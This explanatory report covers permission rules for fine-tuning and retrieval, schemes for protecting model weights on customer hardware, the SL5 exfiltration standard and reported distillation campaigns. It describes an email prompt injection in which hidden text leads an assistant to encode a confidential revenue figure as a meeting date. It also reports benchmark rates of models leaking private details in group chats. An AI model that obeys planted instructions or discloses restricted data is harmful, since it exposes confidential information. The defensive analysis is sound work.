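Anyone in this intersection could have read all the documents anyway, so the model can't reveal a document to someone who isn't entitled to it. This holds however much the model has memorised and however clever the queries are, but it assumes the model was public before fine-tuning.

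### Four documents and three people

Suppose hospital A wants a language model to help its staff with paperwork, and has four documents to tune it on:

| Document | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner manual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment protocol | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trial report | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staffing plan | Yes | Yes | No |

If the hospital fine-tunes the model on the first three documents, the permitted users are {Alice, Bob, Charlie} ∩ {Alice, Charlie} ∩ {Alice, Charlie} = {Alice, Charlie}. Adding the staffing plan leaves {Alice, Charlie} ∩ {Alice, Bob} = {Alice}. Charlie loses access to the model because of one document, even though he may read the other three. If the hospital also added a fifth document that only Bob could read, nobody would be permitted to use the model.

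The hospital can also start from the people and find the documents:

| Intended users | Documents the model may learn from |
|---|---|
| All three | Scanner manual |
| Alice and Charlie | Scanner manual, treatment protocol, trial report |
| Alice and Bob | Scanner manual, staffing plan |
| Alice | All four |

A model for Bob and Charlie could use only the manual, so they may as well share the model for everyone.

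### Choosing the training set

Bhatt and colleagues draw the permissions as a graph, with documents on one side, people or groups on the other, and a line wherever a list grants access. A biclique is a selection from both sides in which every chosen person or group has a line to every chosen document. They prove that a model trained on the documents in any biclique is safe for the users in it, which follows directly from the definition. Deciding which bicliques justify training a model is harder, since adding users usually means removing documents.

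If the administrator names the users, the software keeps only the documents that all of them may read. If the administrator doesn't, Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the biclique with the most lines. The number of lines is the number of users times the number of documents. In the example, the model for Alice and Charlie scores highest, with 2 × 3 = 6. The model for everyone scores 3, and the other two score 4 each.

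Finding the best biclique is NP-complete, so exact methods can take far too long on a large company's files. The proposed shortcut tries each distinct permission list. It collects every document that everyone on the list may read, adds anyone else who can read all of those documents, and keeps the combination with the highest score. Here it tries three lists and finds the right answer. It would fail on three documents that are each shared with Alice, Bob and a different third person. Each list would score 3 (three people × one document), whereas Alice and Bob with all three documents would score 6. Bhatt and colleagues expect such failures to matter little in companies where a few lists govern most documents.

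The score is crude because a mailing list with 500 members can count as one entity, and a hundred canteen menus outweigh a single treatment protocol. Bhatt and colleagues mention giving more weight to important users and documents as a possible extension.

They report no measurements, so it isn't known how much of a typical company's data the rule allows or how good the resulting models are. Microsoft uses a version of the method in Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning. A staff member picks the files and the security groups that should have access to the model. According to Microsoft, the software leaves out any file those groups can't open and suggests other groups that would allow more files to be included. Only members of the chosen groups can then use the model. In 2026 the product was still an early-access preview for customers with at least 5,000 Copilot licences.

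### Conversations with several participants

Many assistants also search a collection of documents during a conversation and add relevant passages to the model's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant may use a passage only if every recipient of the answer may read it, just as it may use a fine-tuned model only if every recipient is entitled to that model.

In a chat between Alice and Charlie, the assistant can use three of the four documents. If Bob joins, it can retrieve only the scanner manual and must switch to the model that all three people may use. If someone from outside the hospital joins, there may be no fine-tuned model that everyone can use, in which case the assistant must use a public one. Earlier answers would need their own permission lists, because otherwise Bob could scroll up and read what the assistant told Charlie.

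Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the danger with an attack by email. Bob asks Alice to suggest a day for a meeting. He also tells her assistant, in text that Alice can't see, to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. When Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds a figure of $7 million and suggests 7 May. Alice sees nothing wrong and sends it. Under the rule, the assistant would leave out the revenue figure because Bob isn't allowed to read it. If Alice reviews her drafts, the assistant could instead ask for her explicit consent to use the figure.

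The alternative is to give the assistant everything and trust it to judge what a group may hear. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested this with invented workplace conversations in which the assistant spoke for one employee and had notes about that person's private life. In one comparison they told the models who should not receive the sensitive details, but GPT-5.5 still revealed them in 26.7% of group conversations, compared with 14.2% when only one person would see the answer. Five smaller open-weight models did so in 57% to 70% of group conversations. Newer models may well do better, but hospitals could hardly accept even a tenth of GPT-5.5's rate for patient records.

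The same test shows that the strict rule would also withhold information the assistant needs. A note about a colleague's chronic illness might also record that the colleague wants to avoid extra work, which matters when the assistant plans a rota. If the rest of the group may not read the note, the assistant could use neither fact.

### Filters, isolation and noise

Bhatt and colleagues argue that the usual defences only make a leak less likely. Removing names and duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation, but it leaves a confidential strategy in the data. A filter on the model's answers can catch text that looks like a card number, but it can't determine whether an answer to Bob came from a document he may not read, and it wouldn't flag "7 May".

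Bhatt and colleagues say isolation has a similar weakness. A system called CaMeL sets the assistant's sequence of steps from the user's request, so text the assistant retrieves later can't change it. They say the email attack still works against CaMeL, and that coded messages can defeat the policies it enforces.

Differential privacy formally limits how much each document can affect the model, but the guarantee weakens for groups of documents. Keeping ε at 1 for a department's 1,000 related documents would require ε = 0.001 for each one, and the noise would probably ruin the model. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) reject differential privacy for access control on principle, because they think a system either enforces access control or doesn't. They also found that telling the model in its prompt to respect permissions was ineffective.

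However, the strict rule is only as reliable as the permission lists. If someone has mistakenly shared the pay review with the whole company, the rule lets the whole company use a model tuned on it. Microsoft's *FineACL* project, which continues this work, studies attacks that exploit such errors.

### What the strict rule costs

The rule leaves useful data out of shared models. In the example, the only model that all three people can share is trained on one document in four. The hospital can avoid this by building more models, but their number grows quickly. Ten departments with separate files can form 1,023 combinations, although Jayaraman and colleagues expect far fewer to occur in practice.

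Many adapters can share one base model, so they need fewer resources than separately fine-tuned models. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three arrangements for a user who is entitled to several departments' data: switching on all the relevant adapters at once, merging them into one, and training a new adapter on the combined data. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short factual questions from ten subject areas, with the user entitled to two. The adapter trained on both areas gave the exact answer 59 percentage points more often than an unrelated adapter. That advantage fell to 18 points when the two adapters were merged and 20 when both were switched on, because the adapters interfered with each other. Training on the combined data therefore worked best, but it requires a separate training run for each combination of departments.

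*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce several versions of a model from one training run. The method adds small modules to the network, each trained on one restricted subject, and the host switches off the modules that a user may not access. It was designed to keep dangerous knowledge, such as virology, from most users. Training five versions this way cost a fifth as much as training five separate models. With a module off, retraining the model on the missing subject was about as hard as teaching it to a model that had never been trained on the material.

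But it doesn't satisfy the rule, because in the main experiment with real data, half of the training batches on restricted subjects also updated the shared part of the network, which every user's version contains. A hospital that wanted Bhatt and colleagues' guarantee would have to prevent all restricted batches from updating the shared part, and the modules would probably learn less well.

A formal limit may also be enough for some material. Suppose a hospital wants to tune a model on 50,000 discharge letters, and no doctor is allowed to read all of them. Under the strict rule, nobody could use the model. But the hospital needs to protect individual patients rather than a secret repeated across thousands of letters, and differential privacy can do that if all of a patient's letters count as one record. Jayaraman and colleagues are right that this isn't access control in the strict sense,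 but an owner could reasonably accept a small, known risk here and refuse it for the pay review.

### Documents from several organisations

Under this rule, nobody could use the cancer detector that the three hospitals agreed to train, because no doctor may read all 10,000 scans. Partners therefore need a separate permission to use a model without being allowed to read the records it was trained on. Mahiru's rules for outputs and Styx's policies on derived models both provide one. Once an owner grants it, the guarantee no longer applies, and the hospitals have to go back to testing how much the model leaks.

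The rule suits documents that the partners already share, such as study protocols and minutes, and it could be the default unless an owner has granted broader access. Someone still has to combine lists from three identity systems, and those lists can be sensitive because they show who is working on what. Bhatt and colleagues don't face this problem because their administrator can see every list in the company.

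Copilot Tuning is also built for one organisation at a time. It copies the chosen files into an area reserved for that customer and doesn't share them with others. The hospitals would presumably have to put their documents in one hospital's account and trust its administrators to set the permissions correctly. They would also have to trust Microsoft, which says its staff need the customer's approval to see the data.

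### When permissions change after training

Bhatt and colleagues leave changes in permissions to future work, but their formula covers the simpler cases, without further training, if the host recalculates it with the current lists. Suppose the hospital has tuned a model on the manual, the protocol and the trial report. If Charlie may no longer read the trial report, the intersection shrinks to Alice, and the host only has to remove Charlie from the model's access list. If Bob gains access to the protocol and the report, the host can add Bob.

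Withdrawing a document from everyone takes much more work. If a sponsor recalls the trial report, its permission list becomes empty, so nobody may use the model until the hospital has retrained it without the report. If the hospital divides its documents among separate adapters, it only has to retrain the one that used the report. In *AdapterSwap* (2024), Fleshman and Van Durme divided about a million documents this way and found that retraining one adapter could take up to 80 times less computation than retraining on everything. Smaller adapters are faster to replace, but the hospital then needs more of them.

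Copilot Tuning doesn't recalculate the intersection automatically. According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, the software records the files' permissions at the time of tuning and doesn't update its copy when the originals change. Someone who leaves a permitted security group should lose access to the model, because only members can use it. But if the hospital narrows access to a file without changing the group, all the group's members can still use a model trained on that file. The owner of the resulting assistant can also change who may use it at any time, and Microsoft doesn't explain in the guide whether the software checks new users against the original permissions.

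In its FAQ, Microsoft advises customers to treat each model as a copy of its training data. Following this sensible advice requires someone to keep a record of which files went into which model. If someone whose data was used makes a valid GDPR deletion request, the customer has to retrain the model. An administrator who can't wait for retraining can immediately block the assistant, or delete it along with its model and the stored copy of the files.

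## The Weight Custody Manifest: running a model on a partner's hardware

Microsoft can block a fine-tuned assistant immediately because the model runs on Microsoft's own servers, but an owner has no such control over a model that runs on someone else's hardware. Suppose a private clinic wants to use the three hospitals' cancer detector but may not send its patients' scans off the premises. The hospitals could give the clinic the weights to run on its own servers, under a contract that forbids copying, fine-tuning and resale. An administrator at the clinic could break that contract in minutes, and the hospitals would probably never find out.

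AI companies have the same problem with much more valuable models. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, some customers insist on running frontier models on infrastructure they control, including clouds confined to one country. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) notes that this also changes who must verify the hardware and software before the owner releases anything. The hospitals could avoid the problem by keeping the weights on an isolated network, but then the clinic could not run the model itself.

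OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside trusted execution environments (TEEs), released an open format called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026. The owner sends encrypted weights, and a key broker releases the key only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. WCM is still a developer preview.

### What the manifest states

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the Weight Custody Manifest format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest identifies one set of weights and contains a policy for unlocking them. The policy lists the measurements, or fingerprints, of the software that may receive the key. It also states what evidence the machine must supply, for example from its graphics processor (GPU) as well as its main processor.

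The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the policy. In the example, the hospitals would together be the builder, and the computing centre could be the custodian. The hospitals would have to trust the computing centre, because it could ignore the manifest and give the key to anyone.

The clinic also has reason to want a signature, because someone could have tampered with the model on the way. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that researchers at ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in an openly released Alibaba model. The article also covers a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, which advises checking a model's signature before testing its behaviour, since testing cannot establish where a file came from. A manifest can link to OpenSSF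 Model Signing, a separate scheme for such signatures.

### How the broker decides

The exchange follows the attestation sequence in the first section, and the manifest supplies the measurements the broker expects. The broker also checks the certificates behind the signatures and their revocation status.

To cheat, the clinic might write a manifest that approves a program that copies the weights, then sign the manifest with its own keys. Those signatures would be valid, so the broker keeps its own record of which manifest it accepts, and a policy supplied by the clinic has no authority.

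The clinic might also forward the challenge to an approved machine elsewhere and present that machine's evidence as its own. To prevent this, the software inside the TEE creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in the evidence. The broker encrypts the model key with that public key, so only the TEE that produced the evidence can decrypt it.

If the hospitals approve a program with an export function, perhaps intended for backups, the clinic can still use that function to extract the weights. Siddique advises checking the program for such functions before approving it.

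### Withdrawing access

The software inside the TEE has to renew its authorisation at an agreed interval. If it doesn't, it must stop answering queries and erase the key. Suppose the interval is one hour and the clinic's machine last renewed at 14:00. If the hospitals withdraw their approval at 14:10, the clinic can keep using the model until 15:00.

A shorter interval would make withdrawal faster but would also make the clinic more dependent on its connection to the broker. With a five-minute interval, a ten-minute network failure would shut down the cancer detector even though nobody had withdrawn permission.

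Whoever installs the system has to connect these rules to the program that serves the model and to a reliable clock. The clinic controls the machine's ordinary clock, and could otherwise change it to keep using the model after the hour is up. Siddique also warns that a key may still be in memory after the Python code records it as erased. The program would have to erase the decrypted weights too, since the model can run without the key once the weights are in memory.

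### Querying and fine-tuning

WCM can distinguish querying from fine-tuning only if different programs do the two jobs. The hospitals could then approve a program that answers queries and leave out any program that trains. If the clinic loaded a training program, that program's measurement would not be on the list and the broker would not release the key. If one approved program can do both, the manifest can't permit one and forbid the other, so the program itself would have to block training.

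The published policy contents also cover only software and machines, not users, so the hospitals would need to build into the approved program any limits on who may query the model or how often.

The format takes some account of derived models. Its test suite includes checks on "derivative lineage", the record of which model another was made from. The hospitals could use this record to trace a fine-tuned version back to their detector, but it doesn't by itself determine who may use that version. Styx addresses this by requiring the new model to keep the old one's restrictions.

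### What OPAQUE tested

| Test | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Public example with an approved program and a modified one | The broker released a key to the approved program only | The code compares measurements correctly |
| Public suite of 91 checks | All passed | The code follows the format's rules in those cases |
| Runs on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers | OPAQUE says the exchange worked | The exchange can use evidence from real hardware |
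| Two independent builds of the software | Identical across 5,948 files | Partners can check that the software they receive matches its source code |

The public example needs no special hardware. It runs the broker and the model server in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique ran it with version 0.28.2 of the software, the broker refused the modified program because its measurement was not on the approved list.

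The 91 checks are split into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release of keys, custody while the model runs, and derivative lineage. They use synthetic certificates in place of the chip makers' real ones and do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence, so a broker that accepted forged GPU evidence could pass them all. OPAQUE wrote the suite and ran it on its own code, so the result is a self-test, not a certification.

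The hardware runs are better evidence that the system works in practice, but they did not test whether someone could steal the weights. The AMD and Intel servers were in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, whereas WCM is meant for machines that a customer controls. The hospitals would still need to test WCM on the clinic's own hardware.

### The reverse arrangement: Cohere's Model Vault

WCM protects a model from the customer, whereas most products that run models in TEEs are designed to protect the customer's data from the provider. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added this kind of data protection to its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that the protected version costs no more than the standard one. Each customer has a dedicated copy of the model on machines it doesn't share.

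Suppose hospital A uses the service to summarise patients' letters. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes what happens:

1. A small program on the hospital's network, the proxy, asks the service for evidence and for a public key created inside the TEE.
2. The evidence has to show that the processor and GPU are genuine, that debugging is off, and that the software matches published measurements. On AMD machines, the proxy checks this itself, with help from an NVIDIA service for the GPU. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes.
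3. If the check fails, the proxy sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts the letter with the public key.
4. The TEE decrypts the letter, runs the model and returns an encrypted summary, along with a certificate of the evidence.

The hospital therefore approves the software before it sends any data, whereas under WCM the owner approves the software before it releases the key. The two checks could work together on one machine if the hospital and the owner approved the same program.

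Kerner found it unclear whether the service verifies the machine once or for every request. Cohere's documentation says that the proxy checks at the start of each session and that every response includes a certificate. The letter has already left the hospital by the time the certificate arrives, so the certificate is more useful for auditing than for preventing a leak.

Cohere can still see the name of the model, the timing of requests and the amount of data, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. The hospital also has to trust the chip makers and the code inside the TEE, which handles the letters unencrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* describes the company's own code as open source, apart from some low-level components supplied by hardware and cloud companies, but Kerner reported at the launch that Cohere was still planning to open the full serving software.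 The hospital should find out which parts of the code it can inspect before relying on it.

### NVIDIA's speed figures and exclusions

Protected GPUs have become fast enough for either arrangement, at least in the manufacturer's own tests. NVIDIA ran Qwen3.5, a language model with 397 billion weights, on its B300 GPUs with and without protection. The tests covered 4 to 256 simultaneous requests:

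| Prompt length | Loss of throughput | Extra time per token of output |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% | 1.6% to 8.1% |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% | 0.9% to 3.7% |

A system that generated 1,000 tokens a second without protection would generate between 925 and 990 with it. Most of the overhead comes from the main processor encrypting the work it sends to the GPU. Many small pieces of work add more overhead than a few large ones, which probably explains why throughput fell less with longer prompts.

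These figures cover steady operation, so they exclude the time to attest the machine and load the model. NVIDIA lists the delay before the first token among its measurements but omits it from the results table. The tests used serving software with several changes that reduce the overhead. A clinic without these changes could get much worse performance, as Asad and Grunseid found with some standard packages.

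NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out a reference design for running a provider's private model on a customer's machine. The provider and the customer don't normally inspect each other's source code. Instead, they agree on the exact software build, the permitted network connections, what the system may log and when it may release the key. NVIDIA says the design keeps the machine's administrators from reading the weights in memory or on disk, but it does not protect against:

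- a malicious software image supplied by the model provider;
- flaws in the software that runs the model;
- an application that logs the customer's data;
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service;
- side channels, such as information that leaks through timing;
- physical attacks;
- an operator who switches off the machine or blocks its network.

The clinic should worry most about a malicious software image, because the hospitals' software would process its patients' unencrypted scans. The clinic could reduce this risk by blocking all outbound connections except those to the key broker and its own systems. NVIDIA's related design for containers also leaves connections between applications unprotected, so NVIDIA tells developers to encrypt them themselves.

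### When the partner owns the machine

Physical attacks are the most serious item on the list for the hospitals, because the clinic can open its own server without anyone noticing. *TEE Anchor* (2026) discusses TEE.fail and a related 2025 attack called Battering RAM, in which a device attached to the machine's memory makes several addresses lead to the same location. Manufacturers would have to change the hardware to fix the weakness behind both attacks. Unlike a guarded data centre, which offers considerable protection, a clinic's server room offers no protection against the clinic itself.

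Cost may not deter attackers much. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEEs, cites the Battering RAM paper, whose full title describes the attack as low-cost.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors using software alone, without physical access. The processor uses this secret to derive the keys that sign its attestation evidence, so an attacker who has it could forge the evidence.

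This would defeat WCM because, as Help Net Security notes, a valid signature can't show whether the signing key is still inside the hardware or an attacker has it. The hospitals could refuse to renew the clinic's authorisation, but a copy the clinic had already decrypted would keep working.

Intel and NVIDIA both exclude physical attacks from the protections they promise. AMD has introduced mitigations for some weaknesses in how its processors handle memory, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. Cohere lists attacks that need deep physical access as a remaining risk, and OPAQUE refers customers to the published research.

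As with Styx, the hospitals could release keys only to machines in a guarded data centre and could also exclude older processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines as an additional check. This could work well if the computing centre endorsed them, but would achieve little if the clinic endorsed its own server. If the model is valuable enough to be worth attacking, the hospitals would be safer hosting it themselves and letting the clinic send queries, provided the clinic can get permission to send scans.

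### Locks inside the model: ADALOC

Another approach is to make a stolen copy useless by removing part of the model. ADALOC, the lock proposed in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* in November 2025, works as follows:

1. The owner ranks the neurons in each layer by the sum of the absolute values of their weights. A neuron with weights 0.9, −1.2 and 0.7 scores 2.8.
2. The owner selects the top 5% and stores their positions and values. This is the key.
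3. The owner sets those weights to zero and distributes the locked model.
4. An authorised user's system writes the stored values back, which restores the model's accuracy.

The paper gives a mathematical argument for why accuracy collapses without the key, based on a bound on how much the model's outputs vary. Under its assumptions, locking shrinks the main part of this bound to at most 0.95^L of its original size, where L is the number of layers. For 12 layers this is at most 54%, which would not necessarily make a classifier useless. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory. In one, a BERT model that sorts news stories into four categories fell from 87.2% accuracy to 25.3% without its key, about the same as guessing.

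ADALOC improves on earlier locks, which fine-tuning weakens, mainly in how it handles updates. It trains only the key's weights, so each update produces a new key for the same locked model. If the hospitals' detector had 60 million weights, they would send the clinic roughly 3 million new values instead of the whole model.

The researchers compared ADALOC with three earlier locks. They locked an image classifier trained on handwritten digits and then adapted it to other tasks. The hardest was CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, where guessing would be right 1% of the time:

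| Lock | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| ADALOC | 88.88% | 1.02% |

The choice of weights matters greatly. The same classifier reached only 28.57% when the researchers trained a random 5% of its neurons instead.

Authorised users sometimes lose accuracy too. On a tweet sentiment test, the DeBERTa model scored 66.20% when the researchers updated only the key, compared with 74.50% after ordinary fine-tuning. On image tests the results were much closer, and updating only the key often did slightly better. This is encouraging for the cancer detector, although none of the tests used medical scans.

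The researchers also tried to break the lock by fine-tuning the locked model on up to 20% of the original type of data. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose to at most 6.1%. On two easier tasks with ten categories each, it reached 26.6% and 28.3%, well above the 10% expected from guessing but far below the authorised model's accuracy. They did not test other methods, such as adding an adapter or distillation (training a new model on the old one's answers). For those, they relied on an earlier analysis of CoreLocker.

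A lock would probably be weaker on a model adapted from a public one, because a thief could fill the gaps with the public model's original weights and fine-tune from there. The hospitals would need to be careful if they started from an open medical model such as MedGemma.

ADALOC can't replace a TEE, because the full weights have to be in memory whenever the model runs. The paper suggests keeping the key in a TEE and assumes that nobody breaks the TEE. If the clinic broke it, the clinic could read the key and unlock the model. Ordinary encryption would also make a stolen file useless without its key, so ADALOC's practical benefits are smaller updates and some protection for a locked copy stored outside the TEE.

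The key doesn't separate permissions either. Anyone with the key and the locked model can query the model, fine-tune it or pass it on. The hospitals also can't withdraw a key that the clinic has copied. A later update gives authorised users a new key, but the rest of the network stays the same, so the old key still unlocks the old version.

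## Outbound limits and copying through queries: the SL5 standard and the distillation campaigns

Encryption stops protecting a model once somebody gets the key, but a limit on how fast data can leave the site that holds the weights still slows theft. A large model's weights take up so much space that copying them over a slow connection would take days. The limit doesn't, however, stop customers from training an imitation on the model's answers, which AI companies have reported on a very large scale since early 2026.

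### A sealed network with weight enclaves inside it

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* how an AI company could protect its most capable models from the world's strongest intelligence services. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from a 2024 RAND report. The standard is a first draft, dated March 2026, from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that companies could reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

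The outer layer is an air-gapped network, with no connection to any outside network. It can span several sites if encrypted links join them. Each link needs two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

Inside this network are the weight enclaves, smaller networks that hold the weights. (They are neither hardware enclaves nor data enclaves.) Any job that needs direct access to the weights has to run in one:

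- training;
- answering queries;
- fine-tuning;
- mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally.

Only approved code may run in a weight enclave. Developers must test and cryptographically sign each program first, and the AI chips check the signature before they run it. Nobody may write and run code interactively in the enclave. Researchers can try out unreviewed code elsewhere in the air-gapped network, in confined environments without access to the weights.

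Signatures alone aren't enough, because someone who controls the host computer could chain approved operations that are individually harmless but together copy out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the chips could accept only approved sequences of operations, or that developers could merge the operations into larger units and check those. They say current commercial chips have no mechanism to prevent such chaining.

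The organisation also chooses a set of sensitive commands that need approval from two people. For operations on the weights, at least one approver must hold the highest of the standard's five clearance levels.

### The outbound cap

The last barrier is a hardware limit on how much data can leave a weight enclave per second. It is meant to hold even if an attacker has defeated every other defence and nobody has noticed. The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the bandwidth. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so stealing it at 10 megabits per second takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

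The standard doesn't set a limit. Each organisation has to choose one based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and the draft lists the right threshold as an open question. The rate of 10 megabits per second is therefore only an illustration:

| What the thief wants | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's written record | 2 kilobytes | Under 2 milliseconds |
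| 10,000 such records | 20 megabytes | 16 seconds |
| A cancer detector with 60 million weights | 120 megabytes | 96 seconds |
| A language model with 8 billion weights | 16 gigabytes | 3.6 hours |
| A very large model | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |

A hospital would have 16 seconds to detect the theft of its written records under an outbound cap that gives a company nine days to detect the theft of a large model. Slowing the connection a thousandfold would extend the hospital's time to about four and a half hours, but a single record would still get out in under two seconds.

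Stealing part of a model is also much less useful than stealing part of a dataset. In the ADALOC tests described earlier, classifiers became nearly useless without the most important 5% of their neurons, whereas a thief who gets 5% of the hospitals' records has the complete records of 500 patients.

### Why the cap depends on the model's normal output

A cap can only work if the enclave's legitimate output is small compared with the weights. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it doesn't hold.

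Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argues that it might hold even for a commercial service. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. If a company's best model generated vastly more tokens in use than it was trained on, the company should probably have spent more on training. Greenblatt therefore expects the number of tokens such a model generates to be comparable to its number of weights. If so, a thief would need a large share of the service's total outbound traffic to copy the weights.

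Greenblatt, who is not a security specialist, estimated about a 25% chance that this would cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that compressing answers and limiting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. Greenblatt later became less optimistic because companies had begun releasing smaller models. Recent models partly offset this by generating a lot of reasoning that users don't need to receive.

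The same principle could help the hospitals because their detector, though small, is still much larger than its replies. Suppose doctors send 1,000 scans a day and each reply is one kilobyte, including addressing. A cap of one megabyte a day would allow normal use, but stealing the 120-megabyte detector would take at least 120 days. The computing centre would have to keep software updates, logs and backups off that connection, or the cap would need to be much higher.

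Companies can also process results before releasing them. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers or sending out only summaries of an experiment. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* notes that some form of outbound limit is already part of ASL-3, the security measures Anthropic applies to its more capable models.

### Costs, open questions and shared use

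The cap makes it hard to train a model across several sites. Each weight enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate about training runs that exchange updates by courier once a day, and concede that training across sites may be infeasible. They don't know whether encrypted long-distance links could withstand a state attacker.

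Private companies may also be unable to vet their staff well enough without government help. They must keep all outside data in a separate area until they have screened it for content designed to corrupt a model, but no known screening method is reliable against a skilled attacker.

The hardware may not be ready either. Some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted execution environment in the main processor, but under the standard, the AI chip should protect itself.

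The draft is written for a single company, and several organisations that shared such a network would have to change a good deal:

- **Approval of the site.** A company's chief security officer may certify its own facilities. The authors already question how much assurance this gives, and hospital A would have even less reason to accept certification by hospital B.
- **Approval of code.** The partners would have to agree on who signs programs. If hospital B wanted to fine-tune the model, the others could refuse to sign its training code.
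- **Approval by two people.** The partners could require that the two come from different organisations, which would stop one hospital from copying the weights alone.
- **The outbound allowance.** All partners would share one cap, so a hospital that ran a large batch of queries could delay everyone else's answers.
- **Federated training.** Sending the 16-gigabyte model to three hospitals would take almost 11 hours per round at 10 megabits per second. A cap high enough to make this practical would make theft practical too.

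The air gap would be the biggest obstacle. Any computer that can reach the protected network has to be in a shielded area with interlocking doors and no wireless devices, where at least two cleared people are present. Doctors could hardly go there to submit every scan. The hospitals could realistically adopt the approved code and the cap, but they would have to give up the air gap to let doctors send queries from their own desks.

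### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. A developer sends a "teacher" model many questions, saves the answers and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The developer can also have the teacher write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. The student has its own weights and may have a different structure.

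Companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling somebody else's model without permission is disputed. The task force had this risk in mind, since the SL5 draft counts a model's outputs among the assets to protect. But the draft's cap limits only the amount of outbound data, not what customers do with the answers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting abilities from its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, concentrating on coding, tool use and reasoning. It attributed the campaigns to the companies with "high confidence", based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners.

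On 12 February, OpenAI had written to a US congressional committee with similar complaints about DeepSeek, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about a larger campaign by people affiliated with Alibaba. In that letter, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

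In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven companies and gave much higher figures:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
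| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

The periods differ, so the table can't show exactly how fast the practice grew.

Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and that these requests included passwords and internal company documents. If this is right, the customers' confidential data reached a company they had never chosen to deal with. A similar disclosure would be a serious breach in any partnership that handles patient records.

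The US government backed the general accusation the same month. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies, five from Anthropic's list plus StepFun. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

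### Replies from the accused

None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Moonshot has since told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model improved because of design changes, not distillation. The US agencies say Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

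Alibaba had not replied to a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic added SenseTime to its own list three months later.

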